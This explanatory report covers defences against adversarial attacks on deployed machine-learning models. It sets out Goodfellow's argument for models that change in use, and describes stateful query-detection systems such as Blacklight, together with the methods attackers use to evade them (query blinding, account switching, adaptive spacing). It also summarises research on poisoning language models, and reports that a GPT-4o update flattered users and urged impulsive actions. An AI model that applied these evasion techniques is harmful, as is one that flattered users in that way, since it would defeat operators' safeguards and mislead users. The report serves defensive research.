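# Dynamic defences in machine learning: models that change while in use

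## Training, deployment and attacks on deployed models

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, face-recognition systems and chatbots all use such models, and all attract people who gain from the models' errors, such as spammers who want junk mail to pass as legitimate or fraudsters who want to be identified as someone else. Engineers usually build protections into a model before releasing it, then leave it unchanged. A dynamic defence is one in which the deployed system can respond differently to the same input, depending on the time or on earlier inputs. Such a system might record the inputs it receives, switch between several models, update itself on incoming data or retrain a filter that screens its traffic.

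### Training, freezing and serving

A model contains a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine the output it computes for any input. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples with known correct answers, such as emails that users have marked as spam, and uses a formula, the loss, to measure how wrong the outputs are. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this process many times. Engineers next try the model on a test set, examples they kept out of training. If it makes few enough mistakes, they freeze the weights and deploy the model. From then on, every user gets answers from the same weights, and nothing a user sends changes them.

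Training and deployment are separate largely because training updates are unreliable. Goodfellow (2019) wrote in *A Research Agenda* that an update "can often ruin the model". Engineers can examine a finished model until they are satisfied with it, but he wrote that they had no way to establish in advance that a training algorithm would keep producing sound updates indefinitely.

According to Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, training a model once takes less work than training it continuously. A team that trains once also develops and tests only once, while a team that trains continuously has to keep building, testing and releasing new versions, monitor every training job, and save earlier snapshots of the model to restore if a bug or corrupt data spoils one. But a model that isn't retrained can become inaccurate. In the course's example, a model trained on flower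 purchases from July and August predicts well for several months, then very badly around Valentine's Day.

Companies that sell access to language models tend to release new versions at intervals and keep each one unchanged while it is in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises developers that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. Some of its newer model names carry no date, but Anthropic warns developers that each of these still refers to one fixed snapshot, not to whichever version is latest.

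An update can go wrong even when people check it first. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT chatbot, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the version before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy, and it went ahead. On 28 April it began a full return to the old version, which took about a day. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI could at least test a finished version before releasing it. Engineers don't have that chance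 when a system updates itself on live traffic, and this causes most of the difficulty in testing, reproducing and auditing a model that changes.

### What a test result assumes

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 2 per cent of the emails in its test set. An engineer who expects about two errors per hundred emails in service has to assume that the emails are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that the probability of meeting any given input x, written p_data(x), is the same in training, testing and use. "Independent" means that no example influences which one comes next, so the probability of a sequence x1, x2, …, xn is the product p_data(x1) × p_data(x2) × … × p_data(xn).

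The flower model faced a change of distribution that no attacker had caused. An attacker causes one deliberately by replacing p_data with a distribution p_adv of their choosing. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on security, illustrated this with a stop sign that researchers had altered so that a vision system would misclassify it. Ordinary street photographs contain few such signs, so a model's accuracy on those photographs is a poor guide to how it will classify the altered sign.

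An attacker can also violate the independence assumption, even with inputs that look ordinary. A spammer can open an account with the email provider, send draft messages to it and watch which ones reach the inbox. The spammer then chooses each draft based on what happened to the earlier ones, so xn is a function of x1, y1, …, xn−1, yn−1, where the x's are the drafts and the y's are the model's answers. Once a draft gets through, the spammer sends it to everybody, and the 2 per cent error rate no longer predicts how much spam arrives. Goodfellow starts from this observation to argue that attackers can exploit any fixed model repeatedly.

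### The vocabulary of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) compiles the field's vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its central term is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Goodfellow prefers a broad definition. He includes a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag when he was deliberately looking for a strange context. A state-of-the-art vision model could only tag it as "material". He also points out that an adversarial example need not fool the model, since otherwise a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 per cent by definition.

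Experiments nearly always use a narrower version of the attack. The attacker starts from an ordinary image x with a known label y and may add a change δ of size at most ε. The attack succeeds if the model gives x + δ any label other than y. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers commonly let each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, about 3 per cent of the range.

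Nobody has labelled the altered image, but if the limit keeps the change small enough, the experimenter can assume that the old label still holds. Goodfellow calls the resulting contest a toy game, useful for basic research but remote from most real attacks. Some evidence supports him. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

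How an attacker finds a suitable δ depends on what they know. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture, its weights and any defence in place. They can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the model towards a mistake. A popular method, projected gradient descent, changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that increases the loss, reduces any total change larger than ε to ε, and repeats. Outsiders seldom know this much about a commercial service, but anyone who downloads an open model does. Researchers assume white-box access mainly to test a defence against the worst case.

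An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. Researchers use the term inconsistently, as Goodfellow complains. They differ on whether the attacker can probe the model freely and whether the attacker sees the model's probabilities or only its final label.

In a query-based attack, the attacker cannot compute the model's gradient, so they send it many related inputs instead. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker estimates the gradient by repeatedly changing the image slightly and noting whether confidence in the correct label rises or falls. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start with an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original in random steps, discarding any that make the model classify it correctly. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

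An attacker who cannot send that many queries may rely on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. They train a substitute model, attack it with white-box knowledge, and send the resulting inputs to the real target. Researchers evaded the email protection of the security company Proofpoint in much this way. Goodfellow's lecture includes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues designed images to fool four image classifiers at once and then tested them on a fifth. They held out each of the five classifiers in turn, and the held-out classifier never labelled more than 6 per cent of the images correctly.

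An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. For example, engineers might blur each image before classification to wash out small changes. A generic attack may fail against the blur, but an adaptive attacker includes the blur in the calculation to find a change that survives it. Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 existing defences with adaptive attacks.

Researchers usually score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within the stated limit. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) reports a robust accuracy of 53.9 per cent for a classifier built with adversarial training, measured on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the limit of 8 steps. Such a figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed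 changes that would have worked. In adversarial training, engineers add adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. It is a typical static defence because they apply it before deployment and the model does not change afterwards.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker supplies inputs meant to corrupt what a system learns, whereas adversarial examples leave the weights unchanged. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that updated itself in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mistrain its spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues observe that both groups relied on the model continuing to learn after release.

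Freezing a model's weights prevents users from changing them, but it doesn't protect against data that was poisoned before training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers trained language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included planted malicious documents. About 250 of these documents compromised every model to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. If the same pattern held for a model that learns from its users, even a large number of honest users would do little to weaken the effect of a few hundred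 hostile messages.

### Fixed models and five ways to change a system

A model is fixed if the probability p(y|x) that it gives answer y to input x stays the same throughout deployment. Each possible answer to x is then as likely on the first day as it is after the model has processed a million other inputs.

A fixed model can still be random under this definition. A model that adds fresh random noise to every image may label one photograph "cat" on Monday and "dog" on Tuesday, but it is fixed if the odds were 70 to 30 on both days. A fixed model can also abstain, since a refusal to answer is another possible value of y. Goodfellow explicitly states that neither randomness nor abstention makes a model dynamic.

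For a system that changes, the formula becomes p_t(y|x, history), where t is the time and the history is the record of earlier inputs. A chatbot's reply may depend on something the user wrote three messages earlier, but the model behind it can still be fixed. The software typically feeds the model the whole conversation each time, which makes the earlier messages part of x rather than the history.

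Engineers who want a deployed system to change have five places to start:

- Computation on each input: the system runs an optimisation before it answers, for instance to clean an image of suspected tampering.
- Memory of past inputs: the system stores what it has received and judges each new input against that record.
- The choice of model: the operator keeps several models and varies which one answers, or brings in new ones.
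- The weights: the model goes on training during deployment, on the inputs that reach it.
- An attached filter: the main model stays frozen while engineers retrain a separate classifier that screens its inputs or outputs.

Authors use "dynamic" or "adaptive" for all five, and they mean different things by the words. Google's course uses "dynamic" to refer to frequent retraining. Goodfellow calls a model dynamic if its decisions keep changing while it is in use. Croce and colleagues call a defence adaptive if it optimises at test time, and they contrast it with static defences, whose inputs and weights stay fixed when the model runs.

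By that last usage, a defence can be adaptive while the model stays fixed. Some of the defences that Croce and colleagues examined run as many as 40 steps of gradient descent on a single image before classifying it. If the procedure always starts from the same settings and the system discards everything after answering, the same image always gets the same answer, or the same odds of each answer if the procedure involves random noise. The function p(y|x) does not change, and an attacker who finds an image that gets through can send it again. This is also true when the optimisation adjusts the weights instead of the image, provided that the system restores the original weights before the next input. If the adjustments accumulate, the answer to one image depends on the images before it, and the model is no longer fixed.

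## Goodfellow's argument that any fixed model can be exploited repeatedly

Goodfellow wrote *A Research Agenda* while working at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. The article reports no experiments. In it, he argues that anyone who finds one mistake in a fixed model can exploit it repeatedly for as long as the model stays in service, and that deployed models must therefore keep changing. He also argued for changing models in an invited talk, *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (2019), at a workshop on safe machine learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in New Orleans. According to Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), he encouraged researchers there to consider attackers who do more than make small changes to an existing input.

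### Random starting points and chosen ones

To measure robust accuracy, experimenters take images at random from a test set and let the attacker look for the worst change to each. The error rate they report has the form

average over (x, y) from p_data of [ maximum over δ in S of error(x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes and "error" is 1 if the model misclassifies the altered image and 0 otherwise. Goodfellow calls this an expectimax metric, since it takes an expectation over starting images and a maximum over changes. He had introduced it himself, with two colleagues, in 2014. They meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, according to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and hoped that its solutions would work elsewhere. In practice the best solutions more or less optimise the metric directly,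 and they don't seem to hold up against other kinds of attack.

An attacker may be able to choose the starting image, so the true worst case replaces the average with a second maximum, taken over x and y. For a deterministic model, the result is 1 if the model makes any mistake and 0 if it makes none. The adversarially trained classifier that Croce and colleagues measured had a robust accuracy of 53.9 per cent, so its expectimax error was 46.1 per cent. Its true worst-case error is 100 per cent, as is that of a classifier with a robust accuracy of 99.9 per cent. Distinguishing between the two requires measuring how long an attacker needs to find a mistake.

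### The test-set attack

The simplest way to find a model's mistake takes no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow adds that the attacker then resubmits that input indefinitely.

Let r be the model's error rate on ordinary inputs and m the number of queries the attacker can make. The attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake, and every later query repeats it, so Goodfellow gives the error rate under attack as

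(m − 1/r) / m

If a classifier has r = 0.02 and an attacker can make 10,000 queries (the size of the CIFAR-10 test set), the search takes 50 queries. The other 9,950 all succeed, so the model is wrong about 99.5 per cent of the time.

This formula treats every attacker as if they waited exactly the average time. That does no harm when 1/r is much smaller than m, but it goes wrong when the two are close. The exact expectation is easy to derive. By query t the attacker has found a mistake with probability 1 − (1 − r)^t, and from then on every query succeeds. Averaging that probability over all m queries gives

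1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m) / (rm)

This formula and the exact figures below are this report's own calculation from Goodfellow's description of the attack, with m = 10,000. They do not appear in his article.

| Error rate r | Goodfellow's formula | Exact expectation | Chance that the attacker finds any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 90% | almost 100% |
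| 0.0001 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | below zero | 5% | 10% |

Goodfellow concludes from his formula that a CIFAR-10 classifier would need an r of roughly 10^−4 to hold errors under attack to 5 per cent. At that r, the expected error rate under attack is actually about 37 per cent, because many attackers find an error early by chance and then repeat it thousands of times. Holding errors to 5 per cent takes an r near 10^−5. This correction strengthens his case, since defending through accuracy alone would require a model about ten times more accurate than he said. Even with that model, the expected error rate would rise to 90 per cent if the attacker made a million queries instead of 10,000.

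Goodfellow doubts that such accuracy is possible. Because some inputs are ambiguous, even an ideal classifier would make mistakes, and the rate at which it would make them is called the Bayes error rate. He knows of no good way to estimate this rate for CIFAR-10, but he thinks it reasonable to believe that it is well above 10^−4 for many tasks. The attacker can also search faster by starting with adversarial examples made on another model. If half of those also fool the target model, the first success takes two tries on average.

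### Adversarial training and certified defences

Adversarial training lowers the expectimax error, but it generally doesn't lower r and often raises it. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven defence papers reporting that the defended model makes more mistakes on the ordinary test set than an undefended one, which leaves it more exposed to this attack. If a defence raised r from 2 to 10 per cent, the attacker would need 10 tries on average instead of 50. The difference is small over 10,000 queries, but it matters if the operator allows only a few.

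Goodfellow extends the criticism to certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change to a given input within a stated limit will alter the model's answer. The proof guarantees that the answer will stay the same, but not that it is correct. If the model labels an unaltered photograph of a dog "aeroplane", the proof for that photograph guarantees that copies altered within the limit will get the same label.

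Goodfellow still considers these methods useful because they help a model cope with a changed distribution of inputs. He expects any eventual solution to deal with both that change and the attacker's freedom to repeat a successful attack.

### Fixed randomness

If a model answers at random with fixed odds, the attacker can't just repeat the first input that produces a mistake, because that mistake may have been a fluke. They have to submit each promising input several times, estimate its error rate r_x, and decide whether to exploit the best input so far or search for a better one. Goodfellow grants that this complicates the attack, but the attack still works in the long run. If the correct answer to an input x is not the model's most probable answer, some other answer is at least as probable. The correct answer then has a probability of at most one half, so repeating x produces errors at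 least 50 per cent of the time. Randomness can therefore at best halve the attacker's success rate, unless the model has no such input.

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes a simulation in which an attacker coped with randomness by submitting each probe several times and discarding those that got inconsistent answers. This raised the study's measure of attack success by 16.7 per cent.

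Even the halving disappears for an attacker who needs only one success. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it labels all N submissions of that image correctly with probability p^N. With p = 0.9, the chance that it labels all 20 of 20 submissions correctly is 12 per cent. If the engineers instead draw the random noise once and reuse it for every query, that chance is 90 per cent, because the classifier gives the image the same label every time.

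They tested this on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who simply resubmitted images, the defence was less robust with fresh noise than with reused noise at every number of copies they tried, including the 100 that its inventors used.

Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness adds no protection against white-box attacks, but their evidence for this is more mixed. One defence they tested, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Its robust accuracy was 88 per cent with fresh noise, 67 per cent with a single reused pattern, and 88 per cent again when it alternated between three patterns. However, a system that cycles through patterns is not strictly a fixed model, because its answer depends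 on how many queries came before.

### Fixed abstention

A model that can refuse to answer makes fewer wrong predictions, but Goodfellow points out that his analysis applies as long as r is above zero. If a rule caught nine in ten of the mistakes in the example above, r would fall from 0.02 to 0.002, and the attacker would still get errors on 95 per cent of 10,000 queries.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, reach the same conclusion from learning theory. They observe that if engineers choose an abstention rule before seeing the inputs it will face, an attacker who finds one error can repeat it, however robust the rule is. Their own algorithm, Rejectron, waits for a batch of unlabelled inputs before it decides where to abstain:

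1. It trains an ordinary classifier, h, on labelled data.
2. It looks for a rival classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the new batch.
3. It abstains wherever h and the rival disagree, then looks for another rival, and stops when no rival disagrees with h often enough.

A spammer who keeps sending an input that h misclassifies fills the batch with copies of it. Any rival classifier that labels the input correctly then disagrees with h on a large part of the batch, so the repetition causes Rejectron to abstain. Goodfellow's criticism of fixed models does not apply to Rejectron, because whether it abstains on one input depends on the others in the batch.

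Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and h. Let n be the number of training examples and also the number of inputs in the batch. Let d be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, a measure of its flexibility: the largest number of points that members of the family can label in every possible way. With probability 1 − δ, the share of wrong predictions in the batch is at most

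√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

and the same bound applies to the share of the original inputs, before any tampering, that the rule would reject. With d = 10, a bound of about 2 per cent takes a million training examples and a million test inputs. The neural networks that classify photographs have far larger VC dimensions, so the bound says little about them directly. The proof also assumes that some classifier in the family labels everything correctly and that the correct labels don't change over time.

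The practical lesson is the need to examine incoming inputs. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with proving that guarantees of this kind are impossible without unlabelled test examples. Goodfellow had argued the point only informally, a year earlier.

### The memorisation defence

Goodfellow proposes a much simpler dynamic defence, in which the classifier stores every input it receives and abstains whenever one recurs. Only new inputs can then produce errors, and they do so at the rate r, which is 2 per cent in the running example. If the attacker repeats old inputs, the overall error rate is lower still. A deterministic model under the same attack errs 99.5 per cent of the time, and a fixed random model can't get below 50 per cent in the long run.

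The defence works best where the attacker loses something when the model abstains. For example, a spam filter can treat any message on which it abstains as spam, so the spammer gains nothing by sending it again.

If the system has to answer every time, it can respond to a repeated input with one of its k classes, chosen uniformly at random. This answer is wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, or 90 per cent for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. An attacker who will accept any mistake loses very little, and a fixed random model might even do better. But an attacker who wants one particular wrong label gets it only 1/k of the time, or 10 per cent for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow's article describes this as reducing the error rate to 1/k, which is true only if the attacker's chosen label is the only answer counted as an error.

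An attacker who wants a particular label needs more tries, about k/r if the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the classes, or 500 in the CIFAR-10 example. Against an undefended model, the attacker would still succeed on about 95 per cent of 10,000 queries. In speech recognition, where the output is a whole sentence, k is so large that Goodfellow thinks the test-set attack is not very effective even without a defence.

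He presents the memorisation defence only to show that some dynamic defence can beat every fixed one, and calls it impractical for real use. One problem is that honest users submit duplicate inputs. If one legitimate email goes to two people and both of their mail programs query the server to check for spam, the server refuses the second query. Standard benchmarks would not reveal this problem, because their test sets rarely contain exact duplicates. An attacker could also exploit the memory by submitting a company's newsletter to the filter before the company sends it out, so that the filter refuses every genuine copy. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era (2026)*, a survey, lists new vulnerabilities of this general sort among the barriers to adaptive defences, along with false alarms and delayed feedback about which attacks succeeded.

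The attacker can avoid exact repetition by adding a little noise to each copy, and the defender can respond by refusing approximate matches, which starts an arms race that Goodfellow doesn't try to settle. Gilmer and colleagues note that sophisticated malware authors already vary their inputs, writing viruses with encrypted contents and randomised decryption routines so that copies of the same virus look different.

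An attacker with white-box access can defeat the memorisation defence completely. They can search their copy of the model offline until they have 10,000 different mistakes, then submit each one once. Every query succeeds because the defence only stops attackers from using the same mistake twice.

Goodfellow hopes that a better dynamic defence could survive a leak. In what he calls "white fading to black box", the attacker knows everything about the model at one moment, but its later updates are so unpredictable that this knowledge soon goes out of date. He doesn't describe a mechanism, and the approach could fail in at least two ways. If the updates follow a known rule and depend on inputs the attacker can see, the attacker can apply them to the stolen copy. If the updated model keeps most of its old mistakes, the attacker can keep using the ones already found. This second problem also affects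 defences that choose at random among several models. Any security from this approach would come from making flaws hard to find, since it doesn't require engineers to remove them.

### The case for fewer errors

Gilmer and colleagues instead conclude from the test-set attack that security researchers should pay more attention to the ordinary error rate. If a defence adds mistakes on natural inputs, they would assume that it makes the system less secure until its designers show otherwise. They also argue that a model should err on as small a volume as possible of the space of inputs a realistic attacker could submit, because a larger volume should only make attacks easier.

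Gilmer and colleagues give evidence that real attackers seldom need sophisticated methods. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a picture shows a hot dog, fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Gilmer and colleagues also tested what was then the strongest defence against small changes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they drew random lines across the images, leaving the digits readable, they needed a median of six queries to find an error. Testing only small changes would not have revealed this weakness.

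Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 paper with four others, but he dissented in a subsection under his own name. He argued that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether many models share them, and whether an attacker can repeat them, and that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. His example was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that increases the loss. It produces one altered version of each image, so the inputs it can reach have no volume, yet nearly all of them fool an undefended model. He also thought engineers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attackers. In one comparison he cited, a defended model was worth its extra mistakes on ordinary images only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

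The following year Goodfellow answered his co-authors' recommendation with the formula above. Lowering r delays the first mistake but doesn't change what happens afterwards. The 2018 paper mentions a result that supports his argument, in which an attacker could reliably find mistakes in a model with an error rate below 10^−8 on a synthetic, high-dimensional dataset.

Which position is right depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Suppose an operator bans every account after 20 attempts and the attacker can't open another. The attacker has a 33 per cent chance of finding a mistake if the error rate r is 0.02 and a 2 per cent chance if r is 0.001, so lowering the error rate helps a great deal. With 10,000 queries, the attacker finds a mistake in either model almost every time.

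The disagreement is also partly about which component should change. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a website could get by with a weak classifier if it bans people who upload prohibited images and lets users report what the classifier missed. The classifier can stay frozen, but the site responds differently to an account once it has banned it, so it has a dynamic defence if we judge the service as a whole.

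### When attackers can probe and repeat

Goodfellow's argument assumes that attackers can easily try many inputs, that failed attempts do them little harm, and that they gain something by making the model repeat a mistake. How well these assumptions hold depends on the application, as Goodfellow shows with two examples.

The first is a secure building where a guard photographs each visitor and a face-recognition system checks whether that person is on a list. Researchers have fooled such systems using glasses with specially patterned frames. An intruder who tests glasses at the door risks arrest with every failure and looks more suspicious each time they return in a different pair, so a low error rate on altered faces is a deterrent. But if the system is a commercial product, the intruder's organisation can buy a copy and test glasses on it in private until it finds a reliable pair. The error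 rate then roughly measures what share of people could get in with the right glasses. A low rate makes it harder to recruit somebody who has both a suitable face and the skills for the mission, though Goodfellow regards this as a mitigating factor, not a complete defence.

Repetition matters less for a model that controls a door than Goodfellow's general argument suggests. An intruder may need to get in only once, and a defence that only stops a mistake from being reused would not prevent that first entry.

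The second example is a detector that checks uploaded images for fakes and is right 99 per cent of the time. A propagandist can safely upload candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags. If it misses one fake in a hundred, the search takes about 100 uploads. Many different fakes would damage the same politician, so it matters little which one gets through. That image can then spread widely, and having passed the detector makes it more credible than it would have been if there were no detector.

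This is close to an ideal case for Goodfellow's argument. A detector that could change its classification of an image already in circulation would limit the damage. The memorisation defence would work badly here because people constantly repost genuine photographs, and the detector would abstain on all of them after the first upload.

Attackers often have similar freedom to probe language models. *Self-Evolving Defense (2026)* applies the argument to software agents built on such models, where an attacker can revise a prompt after every refusal while the defence does not adapt.

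### What a changing model would still need

Goodfellow is fairly confident that a successful defence will need a changing model, but he doubts that change alone will be enough. He compares performance under attack to a logical AND function, which is true only if every input is true. If several components are all necessary, adding one may bring no measurable benefit until the others are in place. This makes the proposal hard to test, because a disappointing experiment with a dynamic model could mean either that change is useless or that another necessary component was missing.

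Goodfellow also suggests that a model refuse to answer, even if an input isn't a repeat, when the input falls near the model's decision boundary, the border between inputs that get one label and those that get another. The model can't move this boundary very far from the correct one without misclassifying ordinary inputs, so its behaviour near the boundary stays fairly predictable even as the model changes.

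Another dynamic defence is active learning, in which the system requests the correct labels for inputs that look suspicious. The memorisation defence can detect that somebody has sent the same image 500 times, but it cannot determine what the image shows. With the right label, the engineers could correct the mistake itself. But they would have to pay for the labelling, and an attacker could increase the cost by sending many odd inputs.

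The last is limited access. Most legitimate users send few queries, while the test-set attack needs about 1/r queries to get started. There may also be a limit on how fast a model can change without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs, so Goodfellow suggests limiting queries per user to prevent attackers from finding mistakes faster than updates remove them. This only works if users can't easily create extra identities. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the search takes 50 queries on average, so with a limit of ten queries per account an attacker would typically need five accounts.

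## Remembering past queries to detect an attack

Goodfellow's proposed limit on queries per user is based on how many images a user sends, not what they look like. An attacker who builds an adversarial example by trial and error has to send long runs of nearly identical images, which honest users seldom do. A stateful defence records past queries and acts when a new one looks too much like an old one. The memorisation defence did this only for exact duplicates.

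### Why attacks send similar images

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, use NES, an attack that estimates the model's gradient from its answers, to explain why an attacker's queries are similar. If the service returns only labels, NES works from a misclassified picture towards the original. To choose each step, it makes four noisy copies of the current picture, submits 50 tiny variations of each and counts how often each label appears. One step therefore takes 200 queries that hardly differ. The attacker can't spread them out much without making the gradient estimate less accurate, because the gradient only describes how the model behaves close to the current picture.

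The Boundary attack takes small random steps instead, so each image it submits also resembles the one before. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On average, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than two ordinary images.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, divide defences that remember past queries into common parts. A feature extractor reduces each image to a short description, and a query store holds the descriptions of earlier images. A similarity test measures how close the new description is to the stored ones. If the new description is too close, the system takes some action, such as refusing to answer, but the classifier itself can stay unchanged.

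### A separate history for each account

Chen and colleagues designed their defence for a service that requires an account. Their feature extractor is a neural network, E, that turns an image into 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different numbers to unrelated images. Comparing these numbers is more complicated than comparing pixels, but a small rotation changes many pixels at once, and comparing pixels would require the service to keep a full copy of every image its customers sent.

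When a query x arrives, the system finds the 50 images in that account's history with the nearest encodings, x1 to x50, and calculates the average distance

D(x) = (1/50) × [ ‖E(x) − E(x1)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x50)‖ ]

If D(x) falls below a threshold, the operator bans the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images if somebody submitted them all in random order. Using more neighbours allowed a higher threshold at the same false-alarm rate, but the benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours. Using more neighbours also delays detection, since the system can't flag a query until it has that many earlier ones to compare it with.

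An attacker who kept opening new accounts still succeeded every time. The NES attack took an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, the fastest rate the rule allows.

Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence with query blinding, in which the attacker disguises each query in a way that shouldn't change its label. Many disguises made the attack fail. When the attacker added random noise, for example, NES succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. The best disguise came from a neural network trained to produce images that looked different from one another but kept the same label. With it, NES succeeded 76 per cent of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. A version of the defence that compared pixels instead of encodings detected the same attack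 only 12 times.

The attacker could also avoid bans by waiting for old queries to expire. If the service kept each query for 100 hours, waiting after each of 97 detections would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If it kept each user's last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could push out the old ones by sending random images. Chen and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $1,500 per adversarial example at Google's prices, compared with $20 for the best attack on an undefended model.

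These costs apply only to an attacker who wants to alter a particular image. The defence doesn't prevent the search stage of the test-set attack, which would take about 13 ordinary images on this classifier. It also misses transferred adversarial examples. To counter those, Chen and colleagues added adversarial training on examples made with several other models. This cut the success rate of one transfer attack from 73.8 to 14.4 per cent but raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent.

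### One history for all users

Banning accounts deters attackers only if opening a new account requires something such as a phone number or a credit card. Li and colleagues object that attackers often control many fake accounts. They traced an attack of 328 queries against Chen and colleagues' defence, which rejected six and answered the rest because the attacker switched accounts after each ban. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found, in an earlier version of *Blacklight*, that such persistent attackers succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time.

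Their own system, Blacklight, compares each query with everybody's recent queries. A single store for all users needs a much faster comparison. With a million small images in the store, Chen and colleagues' method would have added a delay of about 240 times the normal classification time. Blacklight instead computes a fingerprint for each image:

1. It adds a secret random pattern to the pixel values and rounds the results to coarse levels, which removes most tiny changes.
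2. It lays the values out in a row and takes overlapping segments of 20. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), which gives 3,053 segments.
3. It applies a one-way hash to each segment. This function produces a number from which an attacker can't feasibly work out the segment.
4. It keeps the top 50 hashes as the fingerprint.
5. It rejects the query if more than 25 of them match any one stored fingerprint.

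Changing one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 segments, so a near-copy keeps most of its fingerprint. Blacklight rejects the query but doesn't ban the sender, so an honest user whose query is wrongly flagged loses one answer, and an attacker gains nothing by opening another account.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with eight attacks on four image collections. No attack succeeded, even when the attacker continued after rejections. On CIFAR-10 without Blacklight, the same attacks succeeded 89 to 100 per cent of the time. Blacklight detected only 64 per cent of the Boundary attack's queries on CIFAR-10, but this was enough to stop the attack.

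Storage is finite, so the operator has to clear the stored queries regularly, perhaps once a day. According to Feng and colleagues, Blacklight's designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack. That is roughly one useful query a day, since the quickest attack on CIFAR-10 took about 1,000 queries. The estimate assumes that the attacker can't make the queries different enough from one another to avoid detection on the same day.

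PIHA, which Choi, Shin and Choi published in 2023, also uses a shared store and rejects queries. It first blurs the image, then computes hashes from the patterns in small blocks, so its fingerprint depends less on individual pixel values.

### Attacks that learn from rejections

An attacker can tell whether an image was too close to an earlier one by whether the service rejects it. Feng and colleagues designed an adaptive strategy that uses this information. The attacker first estimates from the answers and rejections how different the queries must be, then spaces later queries far enough apart to pass but close enough to keep learning about the classifier. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the service uses. Query blinding has no feedback from rejections, so it can easily change an image too little to escape detection or too much to be useful.

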